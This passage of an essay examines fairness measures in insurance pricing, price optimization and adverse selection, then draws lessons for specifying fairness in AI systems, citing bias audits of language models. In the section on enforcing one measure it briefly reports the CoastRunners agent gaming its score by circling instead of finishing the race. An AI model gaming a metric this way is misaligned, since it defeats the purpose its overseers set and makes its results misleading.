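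| Common distribution (barycenter) | 461.3 | 0.5% | 89% |
| Unaware price | 462.4 | 0.7% | 89% |
| Combined model | 462.7 | 0.8% | 94% |
| Factors adjusted for gender | 465.8 | 1.5% | 95% |

Boonen and colleagues propose a combined model of their own. A neural network mixes two fairer models, and a genetic algorithm searches for mixes that can't improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. The criteria are accuracy, parity, similar prices for similar people, and counterfactual fairness. One mix is then picked by a scoring rule that gives 30% weight to each of the first three criteria and 10% to the last. They chose those weights, and a regulator with other priorities would get a different price.

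Two results in the table look odd. In theory, no price that ignores gender can have a lower expected squared error than the unaware price, yet the discrimination-free price has a lower error in the table. The barycenter method should give men and women the same distribution of prices, but women's average price is 89% of men's. Chance or details of the fitting may explain both results. The table gives no margins of error, so I would not read much into differences of a few tenths of a percent.

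Small percentage changes in error can also come with large changes in price, because most of the error is due to chance. Suppose again that every claim in the example portfolio costs 5,000.

| Tariff | Average distance from expected cost | Error in predicting claims | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate price | 0 | 1,424.4 | |
| Unaware price | 32 | 1,425.0 | 0.04% |
| Discrimination-free price | 50 | 1,425.3 | 0.06% |
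| Flat price | 130 | 1,430.9 | 0.45% |

The flat price moves the average driver's premium 130 away from expected cost, yet it raises the error by less than half a percent. An insurer can't predict which drivers will crash, so even a perfect model has an error of 1,424. A 1% increase in error may therefore be serious.

Accuracy and parity don't always conflict. When Israni and colleagues left out gender and modeled claims cost in one step, switching from a linear model to XGBoost improved claims predictions and reduced the distance between men's and women's premium distributions from 20.2 to 15.5. When they modeled the number and size of claims separately, the same switch reduced the distance only from 20.0 to 19.1. An insurer with a crude model may be able to improve both accuracy and parity, but one with a good model has less room to do so.

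Fairness rules may also affect model accuracy. Huang and Hooker cite a warning from management science research that firms expecting a parity rule invest less in accuracy in the settings where better models would matter most.

### Why a fair cost model may not give fair prices

Everything so far concerns the insurer's estimate of cost. Where the law allows it, insurers may also set each customer's margin based on how likely that customer is to leave if the price rises. This practice is called price optimization.

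Suppose an insurer uses the discrimination-free price to estimate a cost of 550 for every city driver. Demand falls linearly as the price rises, reaching zero at 650 among drivers who compare quotes and at 850 among those who rarely do. The most profitable price is then halfway between the cost and the price at which nobody buys, so the insurer quotes 600 to drivers who compare and 700 to those who rarely do. If 20% of A drivers and 60% of B drivers rarely compare, the average quote is 620 for group A and 660 for group B, even though the estimated cost is the same for both groups.

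Huang and Shimao (2026), in *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing*, modeled the process from cost estimates to final prices on two French car insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. Slides for the Actuaries Institute (2024) describe an earlier version. The researchers estimated costs from 100,000 policies, simulated customers using demand models from two earlier studies, and calculated the most profitable price for each customer. Women paid less on average but were charged a larger markup over their expected cost. Fairness rules for the cost model narrowed the price gap between men and women but widened the markup gap. Requiring equal average prices made the markup gap very large.

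The last result follows from arithmetic:

gap in prices = gap in expected costs + gap in markups

In the city, A drivers cost the insurer 600 and B drivers cost it 500. If the insurer adds 50 to each, prices are 650 and 550, a gap of 100. A single price of 630 raises the same revenue, but the insurer then earns 30 on each A driver and 130 on each B driver. When costs differ, prices and markups can't both be equal, which is the same conflict as the one between parity and calibration.

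A regulator could restrict the margins instead. Many US states have banned price optimization in personal insurance since 2015. In January 2022 the FCA stopped British home and car insurers from quoting existing customers more to renew than they would quote a new customer. According to the Actuaries Institute slides, many of the people less likely to shop around are poor or belong to minorities, so a margin based on loyalty can work as a proxy for poverty or minority status.

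Whether a ban on price optimization helps customers seems to depend on competition. In the simulation with a single insurer, the ban lowered both profit and consumer welfare (how much customers gain from their cover after paying for it), probably because the insurer stopped giving discounts to people who would otherwise have gone without cover. When insurers competed in the simulation, the ban made both men and women better off. Most car insurance markets have many insurers, but customers who never compare quotes gain little from that.

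Insurers could also apply the fairness rule when setting margins. *OptiGrad* (2024), by Grari and Detyniecki of the insurer AXA, proposes a method that maximizes margins while maintaining sales and enforcing demographic parity. This would address differences in the quotes themselves but would still leave unequal markups wherever costs differ.

### How large the welfare loss might be

The Actuaries Institute slides report that a 0.5% fall in prediction accuracy can cut profit and consumer welfare by 5%. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports Fei Huang's later finding that a fall of less than 1% can cut profit by 3% to over 4%. Some customers gain and others lose, even when the average effect looks small. Huang therefore wants researchers to weigh fairness against welfare instead of accuracy.

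That is sensible advice, and the table for the example portfolio suggests why the percentages differ so much. But the welfare figures depend on the simulated customers. If real drivers are less sensitive to price than the demand models assume, a mispriced policy loses fewer of them and the welfare loss is smaller.

Regulation does better in other simulations. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) let a learning algorithm set policy in a simulated health insurance market and found about 11% more social welfare than under unregulated competition. Part of that gain came from better fairness and part from higher industry profits, because the policy pushed insurers into a kind of tacit cooperation. A regulator who cares mainly about what customers pay might not count the whole gain as an improvement.

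### When customers give up cover

Even if a rule applies to every insurer, low-risk customers can go without insurance unless the law requires them to buy it. Suppose no insurer may use address or group to set prices, insurance is optional, and drivers know their own expected cost. If each driver will pay up to 100 more than that cost, all 400 country drivers from group B drop out at a flat price of 450. The remaining drivers cost 550 on average, so the price rises to 550, and the 100 country drivers from group A drop out too. The price then settles at 580, with half of the drivers uninsured.

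However, nobody leaves if drivers will pay up to 200 more than their expected cost. Drivers are also less likely to leave under milder rules. At the discrimination-free prices of 550 and 350, nobody pays more than 50 above their own expected cost, so everyone stays even if drivers will pay only up to 100 more. The actuarial prediction can therefore be right about a flat price but wrong about removing proxies in the same market.

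Adverse selection is strongest when cover is voluntary, customers know more about their risk than the price reflects, and a fairness rule moves prices far from cost. It is weaker for compulsory car liability insurance, although low-risk drivers may still drop optional cover for their own cars, and some people may drive illegally without insurance. It is also weaker when customers don't know they are low-risk. Drivers know roughly how far they drive, but probably not how much their sex or credit score changes their expected claims.

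Accuracy matters more when only some insurers follow a fairness rule. Israni and colleagues simulated a market in which each customer bought from the cheaper of two insurers, one using a linear model and the other XGBoost. In one version, the two insurers had similar claims on third-party policies, but the XGBoost insurer collected about €2.7 million in premiums and the linear-model insurer about €2.1 million. On comprehensive policies, their loss ratios were comparable. Assuming that everyone takes the cheaper quote probably exaggerates how quickly a less accurate insurer would lose good customers.

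Boonen and colleagues looked for adverse selection more directly. They ranked customers by how much a fairer price would save them compared with the unaware price, then checked their actual claims. The customers with the largest savings tended to have lower claims under linear models, which is good for the insurer, but higher claims under XGBoost. These results show which customers would have a reason to join or leave, but no customer in the data faced the new prices.

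Governments can also reduce the damage by compensating insurers. US health insurance marketplaces do this through risk adjustment. Stanford HAI's *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Health Plan Payments* (2022) explains that risk adjustment protects insurers that enroll sicker people from catastrophic losses. The formulas still underpredict spending for some groups, so insurers may have a reason to avoid them. Ireland has a similar scheme alongside equal premiums within each private health plan, and Boonen and colleagues note that the Irish system may be less fair if the scheme works badly.

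*Premium Justice* describes the dispute over community rating as one about whether to equalize the premiums people pay or the benefit they get from being insured. It concludes that adverse selection doesn't always justify opposing community rating. That seems right where cover is compulsory or governments compensate insurers. In a voluntary market without such compensation, a strict parity rule could leave some of the people it was meant to help without affordable cover.

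### Evidence that would settle the cost

To measure the cost, a researcher would need quotes, purchases and later claims for the same customers, including those who asked for a quote but didn't buy. Most of the studies use records of policies in force, which leave those people out. The data should cover several years before and after a rule change, and include a similar market where the rules stayed the same. US states could provide this comparison, since some ban gender as a rating factor and others allow it.

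The researcher could then compare how premiums, markups and the share of people with cover changed for each group. If women's premiums rose by as much in total as men's fell, and few people dropped cover, the rule mostly shifted money from women to men. If low-risk customers left and average claims rose among those who stayed, the actuarial prediction would be right about that market. The researcher would also have to check deductibles and policy limits, because customers can keep a policy but buy less protection.

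## What the dispute shows about specifying values for AI systems

Even if researchers knew exactly who paid more, who paid less and who dropped their cover after Europe banned insurance pricing by sex, they couldn't tell from those figures whether young women should have kept their discount. Developers who tell an AI system to be fair have the same problem, because data alone can't determine what fairness requires. Insurance regulators have spent more than a century trying to turn "fair" into a rule, and developers can learn from their attempts what the instruction has to specify.

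### Five choices inside an instruction to be fair

Before an insurer can follow an instruction to be fair, or a regulator can check the result, someone must decide which outcome to predict, which factors may justify a difference, how large a gap to tolerate, whom to compare with whom, and who bears the burden of proof. Washington's definition of racially equitable premiums named the groups but did not specify how to measure the difference, how small it must be, or which factors count.

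The table gives two possible answers to each question for the example insurer that prices by address alone. That insurer charges group A an average of 528 and group B an average of 372.

| Choice | An answer that favors the insurer | An answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Claims cost: A drivers cost 220 more and pay only 156 more | Crashes: if both groups crash equally often, A drivers pay 156 more for the same driving |
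| Factors that excuse a gap | Address: neighbors pay the same | None: the whole 156 counts |
| Tolerated gap | The lower average must be at least two thirds of the higher (it is 70%) | It must be at least four fifths |
| Comparison group | All drivers: A pays 17% more than average | Group B: A pays 42% more |
| Burden of proof, with few records | The regulator must show that the gap is too large, and can't | The insurer must show that the gap is small enough, and can't |

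The prices are the same in every row. Real tests are just as sensitive to these choices. In Illinois, none of the 34 insurers met a 5% limit on the gap in quotes, but 17 met a looser one. In the Actuaries Institute's *Achieving Fairness in Data-Driven Decision Making*, Fei Huang lists seven definitions that insurers could use and calls defining fairness the first and most challenging step. She adds that laws name the protected traits but give little guidance on which definition applies to indirect discrimination.

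### Why accuracy can't make the choices

Accuracy measures how close a prediction comes to an outcome that someone has already chosen to predict. The best-estimate price is the most accurate one in the example because it uses every factor to predict claims. Its accuracy is a reason to charge it only if people ought to pay their expected cost, which supporters of parity deny. As Fahrenwaldt and colleagues point out, two parties can agree on all the observed facts and still disagree about what those facts mean legally or ethically.

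Accuracy does rule out some factors. Barry and Charpentier distinguish factors that don't predict claims, such as star signs, from those that predict claims without causing them and those that cause claims but seem unacceptable for other reasons. Claims data can show whether a factor predicts claims and may help to show whether it causes them, but can't show whether charging for it is acceptable.

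In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might cause both lung cancer and the habit of smoking. If he had been right, smoking would have predicted deaths just as well, but insurers who charged smokers more would have been charging them for their genes. Fröhlich and Williamson note that the large difference in lifespan between smokers and non-smokers was already known in the 1960s, yet life insurers didn't widely charge smokers more until the 1980s. They attribute the delay to how socially acceptable smoking was.

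At public hearings, there was a similar argument about whether credit scores reflect careful behavior or a shortage of money. A score could be equally accurate under either explanation. According to Barry and Charpentier, policymakers were reluctant to accept that people might deserve to pay more because they earned little.

Fröhlich and Williamson argue that even deciding what people control involves a value judgment, because it depends on how much others may fairly ask them to give up to lower their risk. They suggest first deciding which characteristics a person should answer for, then applying conditional demographic parity with those characteristics as the approved factors.

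### Predicting spending instead of illness

The best-known case of a wrongly chosen outcome comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical spending, which is easy to measure and usually higher for sick people. The algorithm didn't use race.

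The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. But health systems spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from about 18% to 47%.

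The algorithm was well calibrated for spending but badly calibrated for illness. Spending would have been a sensible target for an insurer setting premiums, but it was a poor guide to who needed a nurse.

The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as spending. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health care organizations with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from tools that use traits such as race, sex or age. The algorithm in this case never used race, so checking its inputs for race would not have revealed the problem.

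### Telling a language model to use no bias

With language models, people can give the instruction in plain words. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for recommendations on real mortgage applications with an added race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 52 points higher to get the same approval rate as otherwise identical white applicants. When the researchers told their baseline model to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

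This vague instruction worked fairly well because the applications were identical apart from race, so treating them the same was fair under nearly every definition. In the insurance example, the groups differ in cost and address, and no tariff can satisfy both parity and multicalibration. Telling a model to use no bias doesn't settle whether group A should pay 560, 510 or 450 on average. The experiment's baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, is also old, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to current models.

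In a later mortgage experiment, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open-weight models, which anyone can download, pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white people. Approval rates were similar, but the models still carried information about race internally, and the researchers could reverse decisions by strengthening it. They conclude that auditors shouldn't check outputs alone. Their results show that someone could make these models discriminate, but don't show that the models do so in normal use.

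*Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim et al., 2026) tested six models on 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, varying the claimant's recorded gender and whether the model saw a name and a written account of the accident. Given all the information, no model showed a statistically significant difference between men and women. But when GPT-4o saw the name, it recommended $128 to $288 more for claimants whose gender was not specified. Without the name, that difference disappeared and the model favored nonbinary claimants over men. An auditor who compared only men and women, using the full information, would have missed both effects. Three of the six models showed no significant gender differences in any version of the test.

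The study closest to pricing is Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*. They described each French driver in words, used a language model to turn the description into an embedding, and fed the embedding into a standard model of claim frequency. Adding any extra field to the usual description changed the predictions. So if adding a protected trait changes a prediction, the cause may be the unfamiliar wording rather than the trait. None of these studies examined prices an insurer actually charged.

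### Enforcing one measure

A regulator or developer could pick one measure and enforce it, which Colorado has yet to do. If the measure were published, companies would know what to do and critics would have something definite to challenge. It would also limit excuses. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues warn that someone trying to avoid responsibility can search many correlated variables for one that explains a disparity away. A fixed list of approved factors makes this harder.

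But a system can satisfy a measure without serving the measure's purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI agent that learned to maximize its score in the racing game CoastRunners by going around in circles collecting points, and never finished the race. The stretched address price is a similar case in insurance, because it equalizes the groups' loss ratios by moving individual prices further from cost. A single measure is probably safer as a limit on a system than as a goal for it to maximize, and regulators should check at least one other measure alongside it.

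### Matching the norm to the role

There may be no general measure of fairness, because different jobs call for different norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper, argues that a system serving a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* applies similar reasoning to insurance. It finds demographic parity and separation inappropriate for premiums and recommends choosing criteria to suit each domain.

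A difference in cost may justify charging people different insurance prices without justifying paying them different wages. After Manhart, an employer could not deduct larger pension contributions from women's pay because women live longer on average, but an insurer could still use sex-based mortality tables to price annuities for the public.

The distinction also matters when people ask a chatbot about pay. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested how models respond to signs of identity in a user's writing. The models recommended lower salaries for non-white applicants and higher salaries for women than for men. Even if the lower figures had accurately predicted what employers would offer, they would have been bad advice for someone deciding how much to ask for.

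Roles are hard to use as a guide because people disagree about them too, such as whether compulsory insurance is an ordinary purchase or more like a tax. A general-purpose assistant also has many roles, sometimes within one conversation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values and may refuse to harm others, but it leaves society to decide what that ideal requires.

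### Leaving the choice to a public process

Gabriel thinks the central task is to find principles that people can accept despite their moral disagreements, so that the people who build a system don't impose their values on everyone else. He considers voting and public discussion, and looks for an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same principles for different reasons. He also uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society.

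Behind the veil, drivers who didn't know their address or group would expect to pay 450 on average under every tariff in the example, but under actuarial prices they might end up paying anything from 300 to 600. Anyone who dislikes risk would therefore choose the flat price. They might reconsider if insurance were voluntary, because low-risk drivers could then drop out and push the price up, so people behind the veil still need to know how the market works.

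People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it means. Nearly everyone can support the US rule against "unfairly discriminatory" rates because each side interprets the phrase in its own way. Gabriel has the same worry about published AI principles, since people who endorse fairness may disagree about whether it covers only how a system decides or also who gains and loses. Companies and industry wrote the largest share of the 84 sets of AI principles in a survey he cites.

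Legislators may also delegate the hard part, as Colorado's did when they left the test to the insurance commissioner. But legislatures and courts have settled questions that claims data could not, as the Massachusetts legislature did for race and the European Court of Justice did for sex.

### Learning from people's judgments

People often find it easier to recognize an unfair price than to define one. Many would object to charging similar neighbors different prices because of a ZIP code boundary, even if they couldn't say which rule this breaks. A model trained on thousands of such reactions might pick up considerations that no formula includes. Developers of language models already use a version of this method when they ask human annotators which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats these judgments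 as evidence about standards such as harmlessness, rather than as the standards themselves.

Someone still has to decide whose judgments to use. Gabriel argues that AI can't become ethical just by learning from existing choices, because people can be mistaken, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to expect little. Barry and Charpentier mention underwriting manuals from the 1970s that described women as unreliable and unable to make financial decisions. A model trained on the judgments of underwriters who believed this would have learned their prejudices along with their expertise.

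Annotators also disagree about how to weigh one principle against another. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and asks a chatbot for help. An annotator might prefer the most accurate answer, the one that sends the user to a doctor, or the one that causes the least anxiety. In two datasets of human ratings, the researchers found that annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models, which score answers during training, could learn the annotators' priorities closely, but the language models trained with them did not necessarily learn those priorities. Written principles also conflict, so they don't remove this discretion.

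### What carries over from insurance

This argument is unusually easy to have in insurance. Claims are sums of money that anyone with the records can compare with premiums, regulators can demand those records, and a century of dispute has given each position a clear definition. Few other uses of AI have all three advantages.

Lending comes close, because borrowers either repay or don't. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that Black borrowers received lower interest rates than other groups at the same true level of risk, while women received higher rates than men. A model that used race and gender could narrow these gaps, but using it would be illegal direct discrimination. Insurers face the same obstacle when they try to calibrate prices without charging neighbors different amounts.

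The comparison is weaker where nobody can measure the right answer. Huang and colleagues note that even in insurance claims, the recorded outcome is usually one adjuster's judgment, so they compared the models' answers with one another instead of with a correct amount. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on emergency calls in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. The models showed bias by religious appearance, gender and race when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous, but this bias largely disappeared when the seriousness was clear. Auditors may therefore lack a correct answer to check against in the cases where they most need one.

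Unlike insurers, many AI systems also have no fixed total to divide. A chatbot can give one user better medical advice without giving another user worse advice. Developers of such systems can't defend a gap between groups by saying that closing it would leave other users worse off, although they may face that trade-off when a system allocates something scarce, such as jobs or hospital places.

The five choices and the need for data on protected groups both carry over to AI systems. A developer can write down the choices for each use before testing a system, so that outsiders can see what a passing result means. Language models need more frequent checks than a traditional tariff, because a new version or a different prompt can change the result. Huang and colleagues recommend a new audit after every update.

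Legislators have found it much easier to ban particular factors in insurance pricing, such as race, than to define unfair discrimination in general. The developer of a system that advises on pay could likewise start with a specific rule, such as never lowering a recommended salary because of signs of the user's race, and test the system by changing only those signs. Harder questions, such as whether the system may consider where someone lives, would still require deciding which differences people should be held responsible for.
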